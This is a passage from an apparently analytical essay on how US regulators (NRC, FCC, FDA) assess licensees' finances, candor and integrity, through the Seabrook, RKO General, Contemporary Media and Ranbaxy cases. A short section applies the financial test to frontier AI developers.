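In a 1984 notice restating the test, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission admitted that nobody seemed to have explained clearly how it served safety. A licensee that ran out of money would have to shut its reactor, which is safe. The commissioners guessed that the original drafters had worried that a struggling company might take safety "shortcuts" before that point to stay open. They added that the test had only ever covered whether the money would be available. They considered whether managers would spend it on safety a separate question and grouped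 it with management integrity.

### Dropping the check for utilities

Judge Bork (1986), in *Coalition for the Environment, St. Louis Region v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, traced how the NRC came to stop checking most applicants' finances. Before 1974 the agency's staff gave those finances only a cursory review, and opponents rarely raised the subject. The oil embargo of 1973 and the recession that followed left many utilities in trouble, and opponents began to contest their finances in one licensing case after another. The commissioners found Seabrook's owners qualified in 1978 but told the staff to reconsider the whole subject.

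In 1982 the commissioners dropped the financial review for all electric utilities, both for permits to build and for licenses to operate. When they proposed the change, they had argued that regulated utilities could recover the costs of safety from their customers, and that nobody had shown a link between a company's finances and its safety, which inspectors could check directly. In the final rule they relied only on the second argument, adding that utilities in financial trouble had postponed or cancelled plants instead of cutting back on safety.

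A federal appeals court rejected this reasoning in 1984, in an opinion by Judge Scalia. It held that the NRC's explanation did not support a rule that treated utilities differently, because if finances had no bearing on safety, the agency had no reason to keep checking the finances of other applicants. The court did not say that the NRC had to review every utility's finances.

Later that year the commissioners issued a replacement rule based on the reason they had abandoned. State commissions set most utilities' prices at a level that covers reasonable costs, and public bodies that own plants set their own prices. A utility that needs a new safety pump can therefore pass the cost on to its customers, while a company in a competitive market may have to pay for it out of profits. The rule exempted utilities from the financial review only when they applied to operate a plant. The review still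 applied to construction permits because several utilities had recently run short of money and abandoned half-built plants.

This time the NRC also gathered evidence, sending staff to visit officials at seven state utility commissions and analyzing a national survey of regulators and publicly owned utilities. The staff found only one case in which a regulator had refused money for what the utility called a nuclear safety cost. That case, in Arkansas, was a dispute over how much of the cost of a building that housed an emergency response center counted as a safety expense. The survey was good evidence that regulators would approve money for safety when utilities asked for it, but weaker evidence that utilities would ask, since they did not usually list safety costs separately in their requests for higher rates.

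Bork's court upheld the replacement rule. It pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC decide which financial qualifications matter, and that the old test had never demanded certainty either. In special circumstances, the commissioners could still waive the exemption and examine a particular utility's finances, for example if the state commission would not let the utility recover the cost of running the plant.

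### A bankrupt applicant

Public Service Company of New Hampshire, which held about 36 percent of Seabrook, led the utilities that owned the plant. In July 1987 it told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it was on the brink of bankruptcy. Opponents petitioned for a waiver nine days later, according to the *Intervenors' Brief in Support of Appeal* (1987). The company went bankrupt in 1988, the first investor-owned utility to do so since the Great Depression, according to *A Nightmare Named Seabrook*, an account by NRECA, the trade association of rural electric cooperatives. The same account puts the cost of the project at $6.6 billion. Two cooperatives with small shares of the plant also went bankrupt.

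New Hampshire law made things worse by barring utilities from charging customers for a plant until it was delivering power. Seabrook's owners wanted a license to test the reactor at up to 5 percent of its capacity, but they could not charge for those tests either. If they never got a full license, they would have a radioactive reactor to dismantle and no income from it.

The commissioners dealt with the cost of decommissioning first. In September 1988 they ordered the owners to show within 30 days how they would pay for it if they tested the reactor and never won a full license, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. In December the commissioners set the amount at $72.1 million. NRC staff later accepted the owners' guarantee, which removed the last regulatory obstacle to the testing license, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seabrook Nuclear Plant Moves Step Closer to License*.

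In the December decision, CLI-88-10, the commissioners also ruled on the waiver. They required the petitioner to show that there were special circumstances the NRC had not considered when it wrote the rule, that those circumstances undercut the rule's rationale, and that a waiver was necessary to deal with a significant safety problem. The commissioners agreed that the bankruptcy and the state law together met the first two conditions, because the owner could not rely on its customers to pay for the tests. They found the third unmet and refused the waiver, because low-power testing earns no money and the owner therefore had nothing to gain by cutting corners in it.

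That reasoning left room for another challenge, because a plant at full power earns money and its owner can earn more by taking shortcuts to keep it running. In February 1989 the Massachusetts attorney general, James Shannon, asked for a review of the owner's finances before the plant got a full license. A licensing board refused. In August the appeal board sent his request to the commissioners, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Opponents of Seabrook Nuclear Plant Win Legal Skirmish*. The appeal board thought customers might still not be paying as long as 18 months after full-power operation began, so the problem the commissioners had recognized in December would continue.

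The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused the request in October 1989. The commissioners explained that their concern in CLI-88-10 had been that the owners might never get a full license. With a full license, the owners could expect to charge customers within months, since the ten most recently licensed plants had taken four months on average to reach commercial operation. Public Service also seemed able to cover its costs until then, having reported $91.7 million in cash and equivalents at the end of June. Its cash flow for the first half of the year was $60.3 million, about half that of a year earlier.

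The commissioners did not compare these sums with an estimate of Seabrook's operating costs, although an ordinary review requires that comparison. They also observed that a full license would make it easier for the company to borrow. That was probably true, but it means that part of the evidence that the company could pay was the license it was applying for.

They added that the request would have failed even if the rule's rationale had collapsed. A bankrupt owner might cut corners, but that possibility alone did not amount to a significant safety problem. They preferred to rely on inspectors to spot corner-cutting instead of trying to predict a company's finances, and they told the staff to watch Seabrook for signs of it. In the South Texas case nine years earlier, they had described licensing decisions as largely predictions. The two positions are consistent if inspectors can see the effects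 of a shortage of money more easily than the effects of dishonesty. Inspectors can spot a late repair, for example, at least if the records are truthful.

Seabrook got its full-power license and began operating in 1990. Cordes (1991), in *Litigation Report 1991-02*, told the commissioners that a federal appeals court had unanimously upheld their decision to let the license take effect. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Massachusetts v. NRC*, the court did not decide whether they had been right about the owner's finances, because it held that the refusal of a waiver was not yet a final order it could review.

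### Evidence that money affects safety

The commissioners had little research to go on. During the 1984 rulemaking, one commenter submitted a report on investor-owned utilities by National Economic Research Associates, a consulting firm. The consultants examined reactor owners' financial incentives and whether a utility's financial health was related to its spending on running and maintaining its reactors. They concluded that reviewing a utility's finances was unlikely to provide useful information about safety. They argued that a serious accident or forced shutdown would cost an owner far more than it could save by skimping on safety, and that a utility with other power stations could cut spending on those first.

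This is a sensible account of what a careful owner would do, but it is weak evidence about a desperate one. A company close to collapse may have little left to lose in an accident, while skipping a repair saves it money immediately. The study also compared finances with spending, which is an imperfect measure of safety because a badly managed plant can cost a great deal to maintain.

The commissioners took the report as strong support for ending the reviews, at least for regulated utilities, but they did not base the 1984 rule on it. Three decades later, in a comment for the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, Brock still doubted that any financial test at the licensing stage could add much to the safety that direct oversight of reactors provides. Seabrook has kept operating, and in 2019 the NRC extended its license to 2050. But it is only one plant, and it was inspected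 more closely than usual at the start, so its record cannot settle whether owners short of money are less safe.

### Owners without regulated prices

The 1984 rule depends on customers paying for safety through regulated prices. Many states later opened electricity generation to competition, and the NRC's staff warned the commissioners in 1998 that competitive prices might not give the same assurance. In response, the agency kept the exemption for utilities. Owners that cannot recover their costs through regulated rates must file the information that 50.33(f) requires, and the agency must find them financially qualified (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2004). Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensee's change of status; financial qualifications*, a utility that is about to lose that status without transferring its license must file the same information at least 75 days beforehand.

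Great Bay, which owned a share of Seabrook, had come out of bankruptcy in 1994 and had no captive customers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1998) calculated that Great Bay still had to provide assurance for nearly $40 million of its share of the decommissioning costs. New Hampshire solved the problem with a law that required the other owners to guarantee, in proportion, what such a company owed. This protected the public better because the other owners had more money.

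The NRC reviews an owner's finances when it first issues a license and when the license changes hands, and it can ask for information in between. It does not routinely review them when it renews a license. In 2007, when the owner of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania sought to extend its licenses, a licensing board rejected one man's objection that the owner might be unable to meet its financial obligations. The lack of a routine review at renewal matters most for owners whose income depends on market prices, because their finances can change a great deal over the decades a license lasts.

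The agency has considered loosening the test for such owners. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2015 draft, *Financial Qualifications for Reactor*, proposed replacing "reasonable assurance" with a finding that the applicant "appears to be financially qualified". The division between utilities and other owners remains. The agency's *10 CFR Part 53*, a newer, optional framework for licensing commercial reactors, defines an electric utility in almost the same words as the 1984 rule.

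### Whether AI developers could pay

Nobody sets a frontier developer's prices so that its customers cover the cost of safety, so under the NRC's approach it would need the full financial review, as casino operators do where the law requires them to be financially sound. It would have to estimate several years of costs and show where the money to cover them would come from. Google DeepMind could point to its parent company, and a regulator could ask the parent for a binding guarantee. Independent developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have spent heavily before earning enough to cover it, and have relied on investors for the difference. If the next round of funding depends on releasing a model, the developer is in much the same position as Seabrook's owner, whose finances would improve once it had permission. A stock-market listing would give the regulator audited accounts, but it would also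 give managers a reason to protect the share price.

Paying for a large accident is a harder problem. The Price-Anderson Act requires US reactor owners to contribute to a common fund for accident damage. AI developers have no equivalent, so victims or taxpayers would bear any loss beyond a developer's insurance and assets. A regulator could demand a guarantee before a risky step, as the NRC did with the $72.1 million, but nobody has an estimate of the cost of an AI accident comparable to what engineers can produce for dismantling a reactor.

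A financial check may also test for the wrong pressure, because wealth can itself push a company to release a product. Investors who have put billions into a developer expect fast growth, and a delayed release can cost a rich company more than a poor one. But a rich company can survive the delay, pay for more testing and compensate people it harms, while a company about to run out of cash may be able to do none of these. Having the money to wait does not make managers willing to wait. The NRC left the question of willingness to its judgment of management. For an AI developer, the best evidence would be what its managers did on earlier occasions when a safety commitment threatened to delay a release.

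## RKO General and the rule against misleading the broadcast regulator

The FCC has tried to judge from a company's conduct whether its managers will be honest when honesty would hurt the company, which its accounts cannot show. It spent 23 years on a dispute over RKO General, which it came to call the most burdensome in its history. RKO owned television stations in Boston, Los Angeles and New York and several radio stations. Its parent, the General Tire & Rubber Company of Akron, Ohio, had bribed foreign officials and kept secret funds for political contributions. RKO lost the Boston station, but a court let the loss stand only because RKO had not been open with the FCC while the evidence against its parent was coming out.

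### Trade deals and secret payments

The dispute began in 1965, when RKO applied to renew the license of KHJ-TV in Los Angeles. Licenses then ran for three years, and rivals could apply for a channel when its license came up for renewal. Fidelity Television, a group of Southern California investors, applied for KHJ's channel and accused RKO of reciprocal trade practices, in which one company buys from another on the understanding that the other will buy something in return. The FCC found that General Tire had often bought goods and services expecting the sellers to advertise on RKO's stations.

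The FCC had a reason to care about this beyond competition law. Advertisers normally pay for an audience, so a station has to make programs that people want. A station that gets its advertising because its parent company buys a lot of insurance has less need to do so.

The Justice Department sued General Tire and RKO over these deals in 1967, and they settled in 1970 with a court-enforceable consent decree. In December 1969, the FCC had ordered a hearing on RKO's Boston license, for which it also faced rival applicants. The commissioners renewed the Los Angeles license in 1973, subject to anything new the Boston hearing revealed about the trade deals, and the next year they made the New York license depend on that hearing too. In June 1974, an FCC hearing judge found that the deals had taken place but recommended renewing the Boston license anyway.

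By then the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was pursuing American companies that had hidden questionable payments at home and abroad. In May 1975 General Tire began answering the SEC's questions about its overseas operations. In December one of the Boston rivals, Community Broadcasting, asked the FCC to reopen the hearing and filed 640 pages of exhibits to support charges of bribery, secret foreign accounts and fraud against the shareholders of General Tire's subsidiaries.

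RKO asked for more time to consult people who might know the facts. In January 1976 it told the FCC that the charges had "no factual or legal foundation". In February the SEC opened a formal investigation, and General Tire described the SEC's preliminary findings to its shareholders in its annual report. RKO did not tell the FCC about those findings until May 14, four days after a court entered a consent decree against General Tire.

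The decree required General Tire to appoint a committee of outside directors to investigate. In its report of July 1977, the company admitted the practices that Community had alleged. The report also showed that RKO's records of its barter deals, in which stations swapped air time for goods, were unreliable. RKO kept arguing that the FCC needed no further hearing, and the FCC took until June 1979 to act on Community's request.

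On June 6, 1980, the FCC refused to renew any of the three television licenses. It gave three reasons that it considered sufficient on their own: the trade deals of the 1960s, false financial reports about the barter deals, and RKO's lack of candor during the Boston case. It treated General Tire's bribes and secret funds as adding weight to each.

### What the court upheld

RKO appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears most challenges to FCC licensing decisions. In *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1981), Judge Mikva rejected most of the FCC's reasoning.

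He thought the FCC had judged the trade deals by a standard that did not exist when RKO made them. In the early 1960s it was unclear whether such deals were illegal when neither company had the market power to coerce the other. The FCC had itself decided in 1973 that much the same conduct did not disqualify RKO, and it had not explained its change of mind. The court also doubted that conduct at least 15 years old could predict how RKO would behave in the 1980s.

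Everyone agreed that RKO's financial reports were inaccurate. The FCC inferred that RKO's controller must have known this, since he had repeatedly tried to improve the bookkeeping. RKO denied it under oath, and the court rejected the FCC's finding because the agency could not dismiss those denials without hearing the witnesses. The judges also wondered why RKO would have lied. Barter reportedly made up less than 5 percent of station revenue and had no effect on profits, and the FCC had admitted that its own form produced unreliable figures.

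The FCC had never claimed that the bribes and secret funds were enough to disqualify RKO. The court agreed that they reflected badly on the company, and said it saw little justification for the FCC's habit of treating corporate owners more leniently than individuals who had done wrong. The FCC had explained that a company can replace its managers, while a person may not change so easily.

The remaining ground was RKO's lack of candor. An FCC rule, 47 CFR 1.65, required applicants to report within 30 days any substantial change that might matter to the decision. RKO argued that its 1976 filing was technically correct because it had said only that Community had failed to prove its case. The court answered that the issue was what RKO had left out. Unlike a defendant in an ordinary lawsuit, who may make the other side prove its case, a license applicant must give the regulator the facts.

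RKO also argued that the FCC already had the information because Community had given it a copy of General Tire's annual filing with the SEC. The court called this argument specious, since a rival's filing is no evidence of RKO's openness. The court also did not accept that lawyers were to blame. It conceded that bad legal advice can sometimes make disqualification too harsh, but it did not believe that lawyers had run the strategy without the executives.

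RKO's best argument was that the FCC had never held a hearing on candor, since the FCC had lost on the financial reports for that same reason. The court saw candor as different because it required no testimony. The judges could compare what RKO had told the FCC with what General Tire later admitted. They likened this to contempt committed in front of a judge, who can punish it immediately. They set three conditions for skipping a hearing in future cases. The misconduct must take place directly before the agency and be too blatant to deny, the company must actually know what the agency accuses it of, and it must have a chance to defend itself.

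Those conditions protected RKO in Los Angeles and New York. It had concealed the facts only in the Boston case, so the court sent the other two licenses back to the FCC. RKO could no longer dispute that it had lacked candor in Boston, but it could argue that the other stations deserved different treatment.

### Why concealment counted for more than bribery

The FCC did not penalize General Tire for bribing officials, but it took away one of the company's television stations over a slow disclosure. The main reason for the difference is that the FCC could not check what licensees told it. It supervised more than 10,000 stations, each of which had to seek renewal every three years, so it received over 3,000 applications a year. The SEC and the courts could deal with the bribes, but no other agency would step in if the FCC tolerated evasive filings, and every other station's filings would become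 less reliable too.

The ruling rested on concealment partly because it was the easiest charge to prove. The FCC's own files documented it, and RKO had always known that it owed the agency the facts. The trade deals raised an unsettled legal question, and the false-reporting charge depended on one man's state of mind. The ruling therefore shouldn't be read as a finding that concealment was the worst thing the two companies did.

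A company has good reason to admit misconduct if it expects to lose more for hiding it than for committing it. But this works only if the regulator is fairly lenient with companies that confess. If General Tire's managers had expected RKO to lose its licenses after an early confession, silence might still have seemed the better choice.

The court held RKO responsible for the failure to tell the FCC the facts, whether RKO was protecting its parent company or its parent had withheld the facts from it. The court did not ask which had happened, and it accepted that nothing showed any RKO officer had known of the bribes before the SEC's inquiry. Under the abdication rule from the South Texas case, a company's ignorance was likewise no excuse.

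### Two-thirds of the price

RKO sold the physical assets of the Boston station for $24 million in 1982, according to the Los Angeles Times' *RKO Appeals Revocation of Its Broadcast Licenses* (1987). The sum was small for a profitable CBS affiliate because most of a station's value lies in its license.

In August 1987 an FCC judge, Edward Kuhlmann, ruled that RKO should lose its 14 remaining stations as well, including the one in Los Angeles. He wrote that no earlier FCC case "presents dishonesty comparable to RKO's" (quoted in Time's *Turning Off RKO's Licenses*). He found that RKO had filed misleading financial statements in the early 1970s and had overcharged advertisers on 55 percent of its invoices during a 17-month period in 1983 and 1984. RKO appealed, saying that it had discovered and reported the overbilling itself and that the judge had accused it of destroying an audit report that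 still existed. If RKO is right about the overbilling, using it as proof of dishonesty would discourage other stations from reporting theirs.

The commissioners settled the Los Angeles case without ruling on those arguments. In July 1988 they let RKO sell KHJ-TV to Disney for $324 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC Approves RKO's Sale of KHJ-TV to Disney* (1988). RKO received $218.6 million, and Fidelity, the group that had challenged the license in 1965, received $105.4 million. The commissioners said they would not approve any sale that gave RKO more than 74 percent of a station's market value. When RKO sold two Boston radio stations that autumn, it got $17.5 million of the $27.7 million price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Federal Communications Commission approved RKO General's* (1988).

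The FCC had long held that a licensee accused of misconduct should not be able to escape by selling its station at a profit, since it would then have little reason to obey the law. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Rejects RKO Deal to Sell KHJ-TV* reported that in 1986 Kuhlmann refused to approve a sale of KHJ-TV before he had decided whether RKO was fit. The settlement departed from that policy to end the litigation. Commissioner Patricia Diaz Dennis dissented, warning that it encouraged licensees to "prolong proceedings until the commission loses its will to litigate further". She also thought that the FCC could no longer know whether it was letting RKO off or treating it unjustly.

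Dennis had a point. RKO kept the income from the Los Angeles station for 23 years while the case continued, then kept two-thirds of a price that had risen sharply in the meantime. The Boston ruling shows that a regulator can take away a license for lack of candor, but a company considering the whole case might reasonably conclude that fighting for as long as possible is profitable.

### Proving an intent to deceive

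Later cases have required an intent to deceive, not just carelessness, for both misrepresentation and lack of candor. The FCC's current rule, 47 CFR 1.17, forbids anyone to intentionally give the agency incorrect material information, or to intentionally omit material facts when the omission makes a statement misleading. For written statements, the rule also covers people who had no reasonable basis for believing that what they wrote was correct.

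Licensees seldom admit that they intended to deceive, so the FCC has to infer it. It can do so by showing that the licensee made a false statement knowing it was false, and the D.C. Circuit confirmed in *Contemporary Media, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000) that this is enough. The FCC can also look for a motive.

The FCC relied on motive in *Herbert L. Schoenbohm* (1998), a case about an amateur radio operator in the Virgin Islands. A jury had convicted Schoenbohm of using illicit access codes to make long-distance calls, and a court had fined him $5,000 and put him under house arrest for two months. When he sought to renew his licenses, he first wrote that he had defrauded a telephone company by making unauthorized calls. Two months later he wrote that the conviction was "solely of having knowledge in my mind" of certain codes. This was false, because he had made the calls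 and the trial court had thrown out the charge of possessing codes. The FCC found no credible reason for the new version except to make the crime look milder, and it refused to renew his licenses because of the deception combined with the fraud.

The commissioners said an applicant may try to put a conviction in a better light as long as the account is true. The FCC already knew about Schoenbohm's conviction, so his story was unlikely to fool anyone. It still counted against him because, as the Supreme Court reasoned in the WOKO case, even a pointless lie shows a willingness to lie.

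The RKO ruling does not fit this test neatly. The court said it did not need to decide whether RKO's officers meant to mislead the FCC, because RKO had failed to state the facts. In practice the difference may be small. General Tire knew the facts, was resisting the SEC at the time, and had an obvious reason not to want its subsidiary to confess to another agency. A tribunal that treated the two companies as one would probably infer an intent to deceive.

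A false statement must also be material. Brown thought a fact was material to begin with if the FCC had asked for it. He rejected a test of whether the true answer would have changed the outcome, which he thought would lead to endless speculation. His approach spares the regulator from having to imagine how it would have decided a case on different facts. It also prevents an applicant from excusing a false answer by showing that the true one would have been acceptable.

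The judges in the RKO case expected few others like it, but the FCC soon applied the ruling more broadly. In 1983 a review board within the FCC cited it for the principle that "truth and candor are always in issue". The D.C. Circuit (1993) upheld the disqualification of an applicant for lack of candor, although the FCC had never formally listed candor as an issue in her case. An applicant who lies at an FCC hearing can be disqualified for lying, even if the hearing was about something else.

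### The policies of 1986 and 1990

The rules on misconduct outside broadcasting were less settled. Under its 1951 policy, the FCC could consider an applicant's violations of other laws whether or not a court had ruled on them. In 1955, in a case involving Westinghouse, it said that it gave no weight to consent decrees or pending charges. Brown also describes a 1952 attempt to set a time limit, under which the FCC would ordinarily ignore an existing broadcaster's antitrust violations outside radio if they were more than three years old. The agency soon decided that the limit did not apply when rivals were competing for one license.

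Mark Fowler, the FCC chairman under President Reagan, wanted a narrower and more predictable character inquiry. In December 1985 the FCC adopted a policy statement, usually called the 1986 statement because the agency published it the following month. It limited the inquiry to conduct that bore on whether an applicant would tell the FCC the truth and obey its rules. The FCC would consider violations of the Communications Act and of its own rules, but only three kinds of other misconduct: fraudulent statements to other government agencies, crimes involving false statements or dishonesty, and antitrust or similar violations connected with broadcasting.

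The FCC would normally wait for a court or another agency to rule on this outside misconduct before considering it. This kept the FCC from trying other agencies' cases and protected applicants from losing a license over an unproven accusation. A footnote made one exception, for conduct "so egregious as to shock the conscience", which the FCC might consider even before a ruling.

Under this approach, General Tire's bribes would probably have played no part in RKO's case, because the SEC's lawsuit had ended in a consent decree and the new policy excluded consent decrees. RKO's own evasions would still have counted in full.

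The statement also ended the practice of comparing the characters of rival applicants. The FCC said it could "no longer justify the costs", as quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Alden Communications Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1990). The change made charges like the Bank Night complaint in Denver pointless, and the narrower standard left officials less room to punish a station for its politics. But rivals had been useful informants. Detectives hired by RKO's competitors helped to uncover General Tire's slush funds, according to Time, and a competitor pressed the FCC to look at them. Rivals who can no longer win a license by exposing misconduct are less likely to pay for such investigations.

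The 1986 policy lasted about four years. Representative John Dingell, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the FCC, worried that people convicted of drug offenses could get or keep a license. Alfred Sikes, whom President Bush had made chairman, agreed to reconsider the policy and wrote to Dingell, "There is no scarcity of law-abiding citizens interested in being broadcast licensees." The Los Angeles Times' *FCC May Stiffen Character Rules for Licenses*, which quoted the letter, reported that the policy did not count crimes unrelated to the FCC, even murder. Communications lawyers also thought the FCC would probably disregard the recent stock manipulation conviction of GAF Corp., which owned a New York radio station. Most people would consider that a crime of dishonesty, so the example suggests that the 1986 categories were too narrow even for their own purpose.

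On May 10, 1990, the commissioners changed the policy, as the Roanoke Times' *FCC Modifies Rule on Criminals, Licenses* (1990) reported. They now thought that a willingness to break any law, and especially to commit a felony, affected how far they could trust someone to follow FCC rules. Any felony conviction would be relevant but not automatically disqualifying. The commissioners declined to rank felonies by seriousness.

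| Conduct | 1986 statement | 1990 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving the FCC or breaking its rules | Counts | Counts |
| Fraud on other agencies, crimes of dishonesty, media-related antitrust violations | Counts, normally after a ruling | Counts, normally after a ruling |
| Other felonies | Generally ignored | Any conviction counts |
| Conduct that shocks the conscience | May count before a ruling | May count before a ruling |

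Under both statements, the FCC was to consider mitigating factors. The 1990 list covered how willful, frequent, recent and serious the misconduct was, whether managers or owners took part, what they did to put it right, their overall record of following FCC rules, and whether they had rehabilitated themselves. The FCC therefore weighs the age of an offense against the other factors, and a serious felony can count for longer than a minor one.

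In their statement, the commissioners predicted that people who commit felonies are more likely to break FCC rules. Sikes argued in his letter that when many people want a license, the government may as well choose those with clean records. His reasoning is persuasive for a new license but less so for a broadcaster who has run a station properly for years, because that record is better evidence of future conduct than a conviction for something else.

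### An owner's crimes and his companies' reports

Contemporary Media tested the 1990 policy against the crimes of Michael Rice, the sole shareholder and president of three companies that ran five radio stations in Missouri and Indiana. In 1994 a court convicted him of 12 felonies for sexually abusing five children between 1985 and 1990. His sentences totaled 84 years but ran concurrently, so he faced at most eight years in prison.

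After prosecutors charged Rice in 1991, he entered a hospital for psychiatric treatment. That June two of his companies told the FCC that he had "absolutely no managerial, policy, or consultative role" in their affairs. He left the hospital in October and soon resumed working for the stations. In May 1992 one of the companies reported "no change" in his status and said he still had no managerial or policy role, but it left out the word "consultative".

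The companies later argued that the missing word had alerted the FCC to Rice's return as an adviser. The court rejected this argument because nobody would have noticed the omission without comparing the two reports line by line, and the statement that nothing had changed was false. Rice had done more than advise. He had ordered the firing of a station manager, turned down offers for a construction permit and given instructions to other managers. The managers who received them knew that the reports were false, and the court agreed with the FCC that they had intended to deceive the agency.

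The companies also challenged the character policy itself, arguing that the FCC should not have counted Rice's crimes because they had no nexus with broadcasting. This argument is stronger than its source makes it seem. The FCC acknowledged that the companies had a good record of following its rules, and Rice's crimes were not obvious evidence of whether a station would keep to its assigned power or report its ownership correctly. Under the nuclear commission's nexus test, a regulator would have trouble connecting these crimes to radio.

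Judge Garland answered that broadcast regulation largely depends on licensees policing themselves, so a willingness to break the law is relevant to whether they can be trusted. He thought it reasonable to conclude that someone who would sexually assault children would also disobey rules requiring honesty with the FCC. He added that the false reports about Rice had confirmed this.

His first point is fair, though modest. The court had only to decide whether the FCC's view was irrational, and it is not irrational to think that a serious criminal is somewhat less likely than other people to obey broadcasting rules. The claim that the false reports confirmed the prediction is weaker. The companies lied about Rice because they had his crimes to hide, and any licensee with a damaging secret faces the same temptation. Schoenbohm lied about his conviction, and RKO was evasive about its parent's bribes.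 These cases suggest that past misconduct makes a licensee more likely to lie about that misconduct, but they give little reason to expect false reports about a transmitter.

The companies also objected that the FCC had not treated like cases alike. In 1984, in a contest between applicants, it had not held a majority shareholder's murder conviction against his company. Garland replied that this was before the 1990 policy, that the murder was an isolated crime long past, and that the state had officially declared the man rehabilitated. In 1996 the FCC had renewed the licenses of a company whose president faced child pornography charges. The state court had placed him on probation without a judgment of guilt, and the FCC generally counted only what a court had decided. A drawback of that rule is that the FCC's view of a person depends on how a criminal case formally ends, even when the alleged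 conduct is serious.

The only mitigating evidence that helped Rice was the stations' compliance record. Four people vouched for his character, but only one mentioned his convictions and none seemed familiar with the details. His lawyers pointed out that he had committed no crimes since October 1990, but police arrested him that November. The companies had passed resolutions to keep him out of management, which might have counted as remediation. Because the companies did not follow the resolutions, they counted against them instead.

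The companies also argued that losing their licenses was an excessive fine under the Constitution. The court held that revocation is not a punishment, because the FCC revokes a license when it can no longer trust the holder. The court had taken a similar view in the RKO case. This makes the nexus question more important. The gravity of Rice's crimes could justify a punishment, but a judgment about future trustworthiness needs some reason to think that the crimes predict how the stations would behave.

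Garland did not have to press that point, because the companies' lawyers conceded that the deception was enough by itself to justify revocation. The case is therefore strong authority for revoking the licenses of companies that lie to the FCC, and weaker authority for revoking them because of unrelated crimes alone. A case about someone who committed a violent felony, reported it fully and stayed away from the station would be a much better test of whether such crimes are enough.

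The FCC still follows the 1990 approach. The Broadcast Law Blog describes a more recent case in which the agency ordered a hearing on several Alabama radio stations because their owner had been convicted of felony ethics violations committed while he served in the state legislature. Abuse of public office is closer to deceiving a regulator than assault is. Since November 2020 the FCC has decided most such cases on written submissions, with live testimony only when the hearing judge thinks fairness requires it. Written hearings suit cases like RKO's, where the documents contradict each other, but are less suited to deciding whether an executive knew that a report was false. The FCC lost on that question in 1981, when the court held that the agency had to hear the witnesses before it could disbelieve them.

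## How the FDA stopped trusting Ranbaxy's data

The FCC treated RKO's evasions as a reason to take away a license. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States, has a narrower policy on dishonesty. When it catches a company submitting false data, it can stop evaluating the company's applications until someone establishes which data can be trusted. In 2009 it applied this policy to a plant in northern India owned by the generic drug maker Ranbaxy Laboratories.

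### Bribes and false data

A company that wants to sell a generic drug, a copy of an existing medicine, can rely on the FDA's finding that the original is safe and effective. It has to show that its copy acts the same way in the body and that its factory can make the drug properly. The company supplies most of the evidence.

In July 1988 a House subcommittee began investigating generic drug makers and the officials who handled their applications. By mid-1991 investigators had found that four FDA employees had accepted illegal payments or gifts from generic companies, and that eleven companies had falsified data. According to the FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), every company that had given gratuities to FDA employees had also submitted fraudulent applications. When investigators found fraud or discrepancies in one of a company's applications,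 they usually found more in others.

Those findings are evidence of how far dishonesty spreads inside a company, something nuclear and broadcasting regulators mostly had to guess. The sample was small, and investigators presumably looked hardest at firms they already suspected. But the findings gave the FDA a reason to doubt applications in which it had not yet found problems.

The FDA issued its response, now known as the Application Integrity Policy, in September 1991. One commenter on the draft wanted it to bar repeat offenders from all approvals because they had shown a fundamental lack of character. The FDA replied that it had no legal power to do that. (Congress later provided for such bans in the Generic Drug Enforcement Act.) The policy therefore had to address whether the FDA could rely on the data, and it left punishment to the courts.

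### How the policy works

Inspectors first try to find out how far the suspected misconduct goes. Before the FDA applies its *Application Integrity Policy*, a set of staff instructions from 1998, it should generally have evidence of a pattern or practice of wrongful acts that raises a significant question about the data. The policy defines a pattern as more than one error or act involving something important to the evaluation of an application. A practice is a way of doing things that affects such a matter, and a single act can be enough. An untrue statement can be a falsehood or an omission, and officials must determine in writing that it was material.

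The FDA does not have to prove intent. Several companies objected in 1991, and the FDA answered that sloppiness can also make data unreliable. The FCC needs to find an intent to deceive because it is deciding whether to trust the licensee, while the FDA at this stage is judging only the data. A company with a careless laboratory still ends up on the same public list as one that forged its results.

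The head of the responsible FDA center then writes to the company, describing the findings and listing its applications. The company has ten days to state what it will do with each of them. The FDA's scientists stop working on the affected applications from the date of the letter, and the company has no right to a hearing first. Some companies argued that an indefinite delay amounted to a ban. The FDA answered that a delay does not prevent approval and so is not a penalty. Commercially, the companies had a point, because the first generic maker to challenge a patent can win 180 days as the only generic competitor to the original drug, and it can lose them through a long delay.

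Before it restarts the review, the FDA expects the company to hire outside consultants who had no part in the misconduct to audit its applications. The consultants should send their reports to the FDA and the company at the same time. This prevents the kind of dispute that arose after Three Mile Island, where managers read and revised drafts of an internal report while preparing their reply to the regulator. The FDA also makes its own checks. After a commenter pointed to a case in which a consultant missed false statements, the FDA agreed that it would not accept an audit without investigating further.

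If the data in an application prove reliable, review can resume. If they are fraudulent, the FDA ordinarily refuses the application or moves to withdraw the approval, even if the company offers good data in their place. A company that could replace fake results with honest ones after being caught would lose very little by faking them. To try again, the company has to file a new application, identify what was false in the old one, and have its chief executive or another top official certify the new one. Companies complained that no executive can personally know that every figure is right. The FDA said the signature means the executive has made sure proper controls are in place. This is much like the nuclear commission's rule against abdicating knowledge.

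The company must also carry out a corrective plan. It must identify everyone who may have been involved and remove them from authority over FDA matters, though it need not dismiss them. The plan should cover training, audits and discipline, with a senior manager responsible for it. The FDA lifts the policy only after its field office confirms in writing that the company has completed the audit, carried out the plan and withdrawn any questionable applications. The instructions tell officials to lift the policy for all the affected applications or none, which stops a company from cleaning up only its most valuable products.

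### The refrigerators at Paonta Sahib

Part of the case against Ranbaxy, like the leak-test case at Three Mile Island, came from an insider. Dinesh Thakur, a former executive, sued the company under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue over fraud against the government and keep a share of the money recovered. The suit stayed secret until 2013.

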